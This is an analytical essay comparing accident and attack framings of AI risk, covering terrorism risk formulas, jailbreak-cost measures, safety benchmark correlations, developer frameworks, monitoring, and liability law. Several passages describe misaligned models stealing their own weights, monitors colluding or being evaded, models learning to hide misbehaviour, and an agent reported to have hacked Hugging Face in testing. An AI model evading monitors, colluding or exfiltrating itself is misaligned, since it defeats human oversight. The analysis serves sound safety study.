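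Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected to using the formula for terrorism. He wrote that its faults include that it does not allow for correlations between the three terms and cannot show how best to divide a defence budget. An intelligent opponent responds to what the defender does, so a change in vulnerability can change the threat.

Suppose a power company owns two equally valuable substations. There is a 10% chance that saboteurs will attack one of them next year, and they have no reason to prefer either, so the threat to each is 5%. An attack would have an 80% chance of success, and a successful one would cost £100 million. The formula gives each substation a risk of 0.05 × 0.8 × £100 million, or £4 million, so the company's total risk is £8 million.

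The company can afford one of two plans. It can harden one substation heavily, so that an attack there succeeds only 20% of the time, or it can improve both, so that an attack on either succeeds half the time. According to the formula, both plans reduce the total risk to £5 million, and they would be equally good if the danger were lightning. But saboteurs who notice the first substation's new defences will attack the second. The threat to the second then rises to 10% and its risk to £8 million, so the hardening has achieved nothing. If the company improves both substations, saboteurs gain nothing by switching targets, and the risk does fall to £5 million.

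Cox instead proposes working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind. Qi and colleagues describe the same minimax reasoning for AI.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) show that an attacker may respond to the risk estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He carries out the third. However skilled the experts are, the attacks they ranked highest don't happen. Another terrorist, unsure of his own judgement, carries out whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, so any ranking comes true, even a randomly generated one.

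Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put everything into stopping B.

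But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would and goes ahead, and otherwise he turns to A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The standard analysis leads to the worse choice because it uses what the defender knows now, while the attacker will act on what he learns later. Attackers who use chatbots can normally find this out, since anyone can try a jailbreak a hundred times in private before using it for a crime.

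Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems. That position is reasonable for someone who has to divide a budget quickly. Brown and Cox use small examples to prove that the formula can mislead, but they don't show how often it does. They also grant that the standard analysis gives the right answer where research would barely change the attacker's odds. Where the defender can't tell what the attacker may learn, they advise choosing the defence that does least badly across all the probabilities that remain plausible.

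### Terrorism and hurricanes on one scale

At Congress's request, the National Research Council reviewed risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for both disaster relief and counter-terrorism and was trying to estimate the risks of both on a single scale. The review found that the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art. It found none of the department's other methods yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

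The committee concluded that the risks from terrorist attack and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk". It advised the department not to attempt an integrated assessment of everything it dealt with "at this time", which leaves room for better methods. A working paper from the department had concluded that the two kinds of risk could be compared, based on an informal poll of risk analysts. The National Research Council replied that the poll itself showed this to be a research frontier rather than an established capability.

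The committee rejected an integrated analysis, which converts every risk to one common unit, and recommended a comparative one, which sets the risks side by side, each in the units that suit it. The government still wanted a broad view. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8*, from the Department of Homeland Security, supported a presidential directive that named terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters together.

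The committee attributed this difficulty only partly to intent. It emphasised that an intelligent adversary adapts, but it also cited the difficulty of analysing terrorism's social consequences, and it observed that even comparing earthquakes with floods on a single piece of land raises hard questions. Rarity is another obstacle. The committee cited experts who had concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never occurred.

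Some accidents are too rare to measure with averages. A developer who fears that a misaligned system might one day cause a catastrophe can't estimate the probability by counting past catastrophes. But averages work tolerably well for attacks that happen often. A bank that suffers thousands of card frauds a week can predict next week's losses fairly accurately, although the fraudsters are intelligent and adapt. So whether averages work depends partly on how often an event happens, and only partly on whether it is an accident or an attack.

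The committee also saw numbers that looked more exact than they were. In one briefing, a high metal fence with barbed wire had a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence had 13. Nobody from the department could say whether the ratio between the two meant anything, but the presentation went on to compare such scores in several charts. The same question applies to many of the scores that AI developers publish.

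### What a jailbreak costs

The simplest score for a chatbot's safeguards is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests on a list that the model declines. It is an average over the list and measures how the model responds to someone who asks plainly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, using a particular set of jailbreaks, that get a forbidden answer. It is usually also an average, taken over whichever attacks the tester included, rather than a worst-case measure. But an attacker needs only one success, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts give him a 63% chance of at least one.

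A strict worst-case measure has the opposite weakness, because every system can fail it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests, and these drew out forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. Under the strict measure, a developer who has spent a year improving its defences therefore gets the same mark as one who has done nothing.

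The institute therefore also measures how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the later one more than 7 hours. This is still a worst-case measure, since the tester is looking for a weak point, but it shows how hard that point is to find.

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. It added that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. But the figure compares only two models, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers got the fast result using a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the slow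 one. Expert time therefore depends partly on what other people have already published. Once somebody posts the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker may need only a few minutes, until the developer blocks it.

Other comparisons give quite different impressions of progress. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Users who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

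An attacker who can choose between models is like the saboteurs with two substations. If one chatbot becomes harder to break, someone who wants help with a biological weapon will try another chatbot rather than switch to fraud. The time needed to break the least protected model that is capable enough to help him therefore matters most, and a forty-fold improvement in another model may make little difference.

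### Does a cleverer model score as safer?

Separate measures would matter less if all the scores rose together as models improved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. Fearnley and Habli also use the term "safetywashing" for passing off general improvements as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, so they used each model's combined score as a measure of its general ability. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test, scoring every test so that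 higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

| What the safety test checks | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Answering a fixed set of trick questions | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
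| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to general ability and computing power. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a bigger model, without doing anything specifically for safety. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with general ability, and if anything was slightly worse in the more able models. The more able models also knew more about weapons, but this is nearly true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

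These results give some support for measuring accidents and attacks separately. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. A single safety score that averaged truthfulness with weapons knowledge might stay level for years even if systems became much safer on one measure and much more dangerous on the other.

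But intent does not explain the pattern very well. The trick questions were written to fool the language models of their day, so they are a kind of attack. Later models answered them easily because the questions stayed the same, whereas a person writing a jailbreak can change it until it works. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, involves no attacker, yet it got worse as models became more able. Scores on most of the bias tests had little connection with ability. A prediction that only the accident scores would rise with ability would therefore have been wrong about several tests. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of armchair arguments in general, and recommend that people who design a safety test report how closely its scores track ability.

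The study tested models that are now old, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, and companies have since changed how they defend their products. A later result from the UK AI Security Institute agrees with the finding on jailbreaks but isn't a replication, because it used different data and a different method. The institute compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them.

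### Two figures under one heading

Supporters of the broad definition can reply that both kinds of figure can be published under one heading. A car magazine can print a car's braking distance beside the time a thief needs to get into it, and readers understand that the two figures measure different things. A safety dashboard for the bank's two chatbots could show the failure rate on ordinary requests next to the expert time needed to find an attack. Ren and colleagues similarly treated jailbreaks and weapons knowledge as a branch of AI safety called "security", but still reported a separate correlation for each test.

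The reply is a good one. It follows Qi and colleagues' advice to evaluate safeguards separately with and without an adversary, and it is close to what the National Research Council meant by comparative analysis. Different measures justify reporting accidents and attacks separately, and perhaps having different people evaluate them, but they don't require splitting the field under different names.

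A dashboard leaves the hardest step to its reader. The bank has to buy one chatbot, and a developer has to release its model or hold it back, so somebody must decide how many accidental failures to accept in exchange for an extra hour of resistance to attack. Under pressure, people will want a single number. The committee advised analysts who combine several kinds of harm in a weighted sum to report the separate estimates too. Separate definitions wouldn't remove the decision, since a minister with a safety agency and a security agency still has to divide the money between them.

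The committee was more hopeful about comparing precautions than about comparing risks. A good network of laboratories helps against both influenza and a biological attack, and an emergency plan for a chemical plant is useful whether a rusty valve or a bomb caused the leak. An official can ask which precaution does the most good for its cost without first working out how the risk of a hurricane compares with the risk of a terrorist attack.

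## Do accidents and attacks need different safeguards?

A precaution that works against accidents may do nothing against an attacker. Lin and colleagues borrow an illustration in which Alice uses a checksum. Suppose she sends Bob the message "pay 250" and attaches a 7, the last digit of 2 + 5 + 0. If noise on the line turns the 5 into a 9, Bob gets 2 + 9 + 0 = 11, which ends in 1 instead of 7, so he asks Alice to send the message again. But an attacker, Eve, can change 250 to 950 and replace the 7 with a 4, because 9 + 5 + 0 = 14. The checksum then matches, and Bob pays. Real checksums use better calculations, but Eve can repeat any calculation whose method is public.

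A message authentication code detects noise, and it also detects Eve's tampering, because she can't work out a new code for "pay 950" without the secret key that Alice and Bob share. But Alice and Bob have to keep that key secret, and if Bob loses his copy he can't check even an honest message. The authentication code also can't repair a damaged message. Lin and colleagues' toolbox for accidents includes error-correcting codes, which add enough extra information for Bob to reconstruct the message. On a very noisy line Bob would want both, because with the authentication code alone he would reject one message after another.

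Neither kind of code protects Bob from Alice. If she types 2,500 by mistake, the keyed code confirms the wrong amount. If she is a swindler demanding money that Bob doesn't owe, the code proves only that the demand came from her. Like the swindler, the man who asked a chatbot for malware sent a request that nobody had tampered with, so the developer has to judge what he is asking for.

Watermarks on AI-generated text and pictures have the same weakness as checksums. A watermark is a pattern the developer hides in the output for software to detect later. Qi and colleagues consider watermarks useful for telling honest people what a machine has made, but someone determined to deceive can remove them. For any watermarked text, there is in theory another with the same meaning and no watermark. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers may write rules suited to honest labelling and expect those rules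 to stop deception as well.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It focuses on systems at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm means harm that significantly damages humanity, so a car crash doesn't count.

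"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" identifies four areas of risk. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives people convincing answers it knows are wrong. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

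Shah and colleagues group harms by the safeguards they call for, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. They therefore ask who, if anyone, has bad intent. Suppose an AI agent running a company's power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout. If the agent didn't know that the line needed maintenance, it made a mistake, and better testing might have prevented the blackout. If a saboteur told it to overload the line, the company needed better control over who gave it instructions. If it knew what would happen and nobody had told it to do this, the company needed protection from the agent itself.

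The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, which would combine misalignment with misuse. The line between misalignment and mistakes also depends on what the system "knows", which is hard to establish from outside. Shah and colleagues use the word so broadly that it covers even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training.

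The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, for example through testing, gradual release and "shields" that check an AI system's actions. Structural risks usually need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't provide alone. The paper therefore sets aside most of what a safety engineer in another industry would consider the main job.

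| Safeguard | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks | Use AI to help people judge the model's work, and train it on cases where it goes wrong |
| Monitoring | Look for users who seek dangerous help | Look for harmful actions by the model |
| Limits on access | Decide who may use the model and for what | Decide which tools, data and computers the model may use |
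| Adversarial testing | Testers act as malicious users | Testers retrain or instruct the model to try to cause harm |

Of the safeguards, training differs most between accidents and attacks. A developer teaching a model to refuse needs to know which requests are dangerous and how people disguise them. Preventing misalignment requires the developer to recognise bad work even when the model knows more than the person checking it. Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. This would do little against a malicious user, who may want a correct answer.

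The other three rows are more alike, because Shah and colleagues took many of their protections against a misaligned model from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing. The bank limits what he can open, records what he does and looks for unusual behaviour. This is awkward for definitions that separate safety from security by human intent. Under those definitions, the harm a misaligned model does belongs to safety because no person intends it, yet many of the protections against it come from security. The researcher Richard Ngo goes further, arguing that the technical work on misuse and misalignment is largely the same.

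### One company framework, two lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers both misuse and misalignment. In it, OpenAI starts with what a model can do and only then considers who might cause the harm. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. The framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

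Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI considers two ways the harm could happen. A malicious user could cause it with the model's help, or a misaligned model could cause it on its own. The framework lists separate safeguards for each. Against malicious users, OpenAI may rely on refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring, and access limited to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it may show that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows human values and instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the permissions it would need to do harm.

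The required safeguards depend on the ability. For a model with High biological or chemical ability, OpenAI requires protection against theft and, before release, against misuse. For High cyber ability, it also requires safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model at large scale internally because, it explains, a model good at hacking might get past the barriers and monitoring it relies on to manage every other risk. High self-improvement ability requires only protection against theft, although OpenAI says that any High model that can also carry out long tasks without human direction may need a misalignment report.

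A document that covers both dangers may handle one better than the other. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new attention to misalignment during internal use as a big improvement on the previous version's single sentence about alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objects that the framework generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

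OpenAI presents the evidence for each model in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and acknowledges that this parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

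In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had no safeguards ready for a Critical model and said it would halt development until it had specified some. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement still covers "cyber abuse" and "alignment and monitoring" under separate headings.

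In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the safeguards by stage instead. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Protections against misuse and misalignment share a heading only at the last stage, public release. This order makes sense, because a misaligned model can do harm before it has any customers. But employees can be malicious too, and the 2025 framework requires safeguards for Critical models to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company.

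### Who may use the model

The 2025 framework mentions restricting access to trusted people only in its list of safeguards against malicious users. This safeguard became much more important in September 2026, when Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

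Such a restriction makes the group smaller and changes who is in it. Suppose a developer could sell an AI agent to a million customers, of whom 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Each customer gives the agent 100 tasks a month, and on one task in a million it does serious damage that nobody asked for, through a fault or misalignment. The developer could instead admit only 5,000 customers, either by lottery or by vetting applicants well enough that only 1 in a million of those admitted is malicious.

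| Release | Customers | Malicious customers, on average | Unintended incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Lottery | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vetting | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Vetting works no better than the lottery against faults and misalignment, but a hundred times better against malicious use. For faults and misalignment, all the improvement comes from having fewer customers, and it disappears if the developer admits more.

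The figures may overstate the benefit of vetting, because the customers who pass are likely to be security companies and other heavy users. If each of them gives the agent 2,000 tasks a month, the number of unintended incidents rises from 0.5 to 10. These customers may also give the agent access to more sensitive computers, where an error does more damage. But professionals are more likely to notice that an agent is behaving oddly, and a developer with 5,000 known customers can warn them all in an afternoon.

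Vetting customers doesn't change the model's own aims, so a fault in the model that Anthropic released in September could appear at either level of safeguards. Vetting also can't help when there are no customers involved. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, from October 2026, reports that an autonomous OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

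Limits on the agent itself help more against misalignment than against misuse. If an agent has no internet connection and can't change files outside one folder, it has fewer ways to do harm, whatever it is trying to do. But a malicious user who only wants information can still copy the answer and use it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues recommend restricting a dangerous model to vetted use cases as well as vetted people. Limiting use cases helps with accidents too, since a developer can refuse to let even an honest customer connect the model to a power station.

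A company that says it has restricted a dangerous model to trusted users has therefore given useful information about the risk of malicious use, but very little about the risk of misalignment. Under the broad definition, it could simply call the restriction a "safety measure", and a minister might think it covered both risks.

### Where the safeguards conflict

A refusal that stops an attacker can also stop a defender. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the same progress strengthens cyberdefences and enables attacks. A hospital technician checking whether someone could break in through an old program has to ask almost the same question as an attacker. If a chatbot refuses them both, the technician may leave the flaw in place while the attacker finds another chatbot.

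Vetting eases this conflict because the developer can relax the refusals for the technician. But small organisations may have nobody who can apply for it. The dental practice whose records the malware locked would probably not be on the list of trusted defenders, although it needed the help as much as a bank would. A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Shah and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a good way to do this, and that removing the knowledge might damage too many legitimate uses.

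Openness causes a similar conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that seeing how a model reaches its decisions helps engineers find errors, but can also show attackers where the model is weak. Inspection may also help defenders discover that someone has tampered with the model. The conflict is sharpest when a developer publishes the weights, because outside researchers can then examine the whole model, but anyone can also undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Shah and colleagues want companies to give fewer people direct access to the weights and have everyone else work through protected interfaces that still allow ordinary research. They warn that such measures are often costly and can delay useful work.

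A large emergency stop button within everyone's reach is useful in an accident, but it also lets a saboteur shut the system down. Lin and colleagues conclude that such fail-safes need protection of their own. If that protection is a password, someone has to remember it during an emergency.

Training a model to withstand attacks can also make it less accurate for honest users. Qi and colleagues report this for adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs designed to fool it. Suppose software can read road signs using either of two clues. The fine texture of the sign gives the right answer 99% of the time, but an attacker can alter it with a few specks of paint. The large printed number gives the right answer 95% of the time and is much harder to disguise. Adversarial training makes the software rely more on the number. The software is then harder to fool, but it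 misreads 5 ordinary signs in 100 instead of 1. A driver on a quiet road, where an attack is unlikely, could be worse off overall.

### The obedient model

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment itself creates a deeper conflict, because making an AI system do what people want also makes it more useful to people who want to do harm. The paper is about future AGI, which it takes to be better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might seize power for its own ends, while whoever controls an aligned one might use it to seize power.

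They support this with current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use the method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But a helpful and honest model is also a better assistant to a poisoner, who needs accurate instructions. Harmlessness training works against this, but jailbreaks can bypass it and a little further training can remove it. A developer, or a government that coerces one, could use the same method to give a model different goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the developers of constitutional AI, a related method, admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

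A developer could try to avoid the conflict by giving the system fixed values, so that it refuses a tyrant's orders. But if the developer chose those values badly, the system might also resist correction. Safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct them after building them, but a tyrant can then change them too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that aligning a system with fixed values carries more risk of misalignment, while aligning it to follow changing instructions carries more risk of misuse.

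OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour contain a version of this conflict. CNA reports that the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, and another is minimising harm. When a user wants malware, following his intent would conflict with minimising harm. OpenAI counts its own intent and that of developers who build on its models as well as the user's, which gives the model grounds to refuse. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

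Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about misuse necessarily speculative, and it depends on what "alignment" includes. An obedient model helps criminals, but developers also use alignment training to teach models to refuse them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some alignment methods might not increase the risk of misuse at all. They see no direct way for robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, to lead to misuse.

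This conflict gives the broad definition some support. A team responsible only for unintended harm could count a perfectly obedient model as a success and leave another department to find out how people misuse it. Since both problems depend on the same training, someone has to consider them together before training begins.

### Safeguards that serve both purposes

Tests of dangerous abilities are useful whoever might cause the harm. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack, a criminal can't get a plan from it and a misaligned version can't carry out the attack. Shah and colleagues accept this lack of ability as a reason to consider a model safe from both dangers, though they expect it may soon stop applying to misalignment. Protecting the weights also helps with both, by making it harder for a thief to steal the model and for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 framework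 requires this protection at the High threshold for all three abilities it tracks.

Defences outside the AI company can also help. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to quickly repair flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Once a water company has fixed a flaw, neither a criminal using a chatbot nor an AI agent that nobody told to attack can exploit it.

Monitoring is the most important shared safeguard, and the only one here with a reported computing overhead. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting such overhead by having a monitor that uses little computing check everything and pass only suspicious cases to a better one. For example, if the first check takes 1% as much computing as the original work, the thorough check takes as much as the work itself, and 2% of cases are passed on, monitoring adds 3%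 in total. Checking everything thoroughly would add 100%. The approach depends on the first monitor noticing the cases that matter, which both criminals and misaligned models have an incentive to disguise.

The same monitoring system still has to look for different things. Evidence of malicious use may be spread over weeks of innocent-looking requests from one account, so the monitor needs the user's history. Evidence of misalignment is in the agent's own actions, perhaps while it works for an honest customer. OpenAI's framework allows monitoring to catch a malicious user after the model has given some help, as long as this happens before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, but oversight of a misaligned model has to prevent the harmful action itself.

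An AI system that monitors a misaligned model may be misaligned too and fail to report what it sees, a problem that a malicious customer usually doesn't create. Shah and colleagues want any case for relying on monitoring to address such collusion. They also warn against using a monitor's alarms to train the model, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

The company's response to an alarm also differs. It can close a criminal's account and leave everyone else's open. But if the model itself is at fault, closing the account punishes a customer who did nothing wrong, while all the others keep using the same model.

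## Who is responsible when the harm comes through an attacker?

After a developer closes the account of a criminal who misused its model, his victims may still want compensation. He may be abroad, in prison or penniless, so they will probably turn to the developer, which has money. Whether a court makes the developer pay depends partly on whether the harm was accidental or someone else caused it deliberately.

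Suppose an AI system that controls the hot water at a public swimming pool misreads a sensor and sends near-boiling water to the showers, scalding eight bathers. In the United States, the bathers could try two kinds of claim. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for injuries even if it was careful, although lawyers disagree about whether software is a product. Under negligence, the bathers have to show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused their injuries. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which means that a sensible developer would have expected this kind of harm from this kind of carelessness, even if not the exact fault. Scalding is an obvious danger of a system that controls hot water, so the bathers would have little difficulty showing this.

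Now suppose the pool has ordinary controls, and a sacked employee wants revenge. He gets a general-purpose chatbot to write a program that takes over the controls through the internet, and uses it to scald the same eight people. His crime is an intervening act, meaning something another person does between the developer's conduct and the injury. If a court finds the crime independent or unexpected enough, it may decide that it breaks the causal link. The developer would then owe the bathers nothing, even if it was careless.

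American courts often hold a careless person liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the danger of that crime was what made the conduct careless. Suppose a landlord on a street full of burglaries never repairs the front door lock, and thieves empty the flats. Blaming the burglars is a weak excuse, because the lock was there to keep them out.

### With safeguards and without

Qi and colleagues think a company could be liable in the United States, with caveats, if it installs no safeguards and a failure of its model causes real harm. They contrast this with a company that follows best practice but whose users get past its safeguards and use the model for harmful purposes. Citing 2023 work by Peter Henderson and colleagues, they suggest that the users' conduct might break the causal link between the company and the harm.

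This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because only the second case clearly involves an attacker. A fairer comparison would include the sacked employee in both cases.

In the first version, the developer has done nothing to stop its chatbot from helping criminals. The employee types his request in plain words and gets his program within a minute. The developer can still argue that the employee was the one who attacked the pool, and a jury might well give him most of the blame. But a chatbot developer should expect hackers, just as the landlord expects burglars. The bathers' lawyers could also show that competing chatbots refuse the same request.

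In the second version, the developer has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and monitored accounts for suspicious use. The employee spends three weeks disguising his request before one attempt works. The bathers now have to show that the developer should have done more, and that the criminal's three weeks of determined effort did not break the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm.

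The bathers have the same burns in both versions, but their legal case is much weaker in the second. Qi and colleagues' view that an attacker creates a security problem only by breaking a safeguard makes more sense for deciding liability than it did as a definition. The safeguard is evidence that the developer took care, and the criminal's work to defeat it is evidence that he acted independently.

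Foreseeability alone can't decide the second version. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so any well-informed developer can foresee that somebody will get through. If that were enough for liability, developers would be liable for every successful jailbreak. A court would therefore have to decide how much protection was reasonable. Qi and colleagues point out that courts had no settled industry practice to use as a standard, which helps developers shift liability away from themselves. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI.

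The lack of a standard could also hurt the developer, because a jury that has just heard from eight burned bathers may easily think of another precaution the developer could have taken.

### What reasonable care costs

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

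*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so one compares the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces *P* × *L*. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will use the chatbot for an attack like the one on the pool, causing $20 million of harm. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. Monitoring requests about industrial controls would cost the developer $300,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.2%. It would prevent $360,000 of harm a year on average, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent by Hand's test.

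But if half of the attackers the monitoring turns away get the program from another chatbot, it prevents only $180,000 of harm, and the developer can reasonably leave it out. Other developers can do the same calculation, each relying on the others' lack of monitoring, until nobody installs any. A company can't use this excuse for the accident, because if its system had read the sensor correctly, no competitor's chatbot would have scalded the bathers instead.

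The 2% is invented, of course, and a real developer could not look it up, because attackers choose how often to attack.

A court may also divide the blame. Suppose a jury assigns 90% of the responsibility to the employee and 10% to the developer, and the bathers' losses come to $4 million. The developer pays $400,000 if the state limits each defendant to its own share. If the state instead holds each defendant liable for the full amount, the developer might pay all $4 million, because the employee has no money.

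A judge can decide a negligence claim without settling whether malicious use is a "safety" problem. The definition matters more when a legislature lists in advance the dangers that developers have to prepare for.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to stop their models from causing or materially enabling catastrophic harm. The bill would also have let the state's Attorney General sue them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

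Critics held that a developer should not be held responsible for what criminals do with a general tool. They compared developers to steelmakers, which aren't liable for stabbings and couldn't stay in business if they were. Supporters replied that developers are best able to prevent the harm, because they decide what a model learns and which requests it refuses. Victims may never have heard of the model and can't protect themselves from its misuse.

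The critics' argument applies only to malicious use. People would still blame the steelmaker if one of its girders snapped under an ordinary load. If SB 1047 had covered only accidents, its critics would have needed different objections, about cost or the difficulty of predicting what a model will do. So the dispute was partly about whether one duty of care should cover both accidents and malicious use.

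The comparison with steel also fits some models better than others. A steelmaker doesn't see what people do with its steel after selling it, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every request and can refuse any of them. A developer that publishes its model's weights is much more like the steelmaker, because it can't see what people do with them. Supporters could answer that the developer knew this when it chose to publish. The argument about general tools therefore supports duties that vary with a developer's degree of control much more than it supports having no duty at all.

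A similar argument partly succeeded in Europe. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included violations of fundamental rights among the core risks that developers had to manage. The third draft moved them to a secondary category. The drafters explained that developers can't know all the uses of a general model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. But the final list of core risks still included weapons and cyberattacks, which also depend on how other people use a general model.

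After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### Four sets of rules

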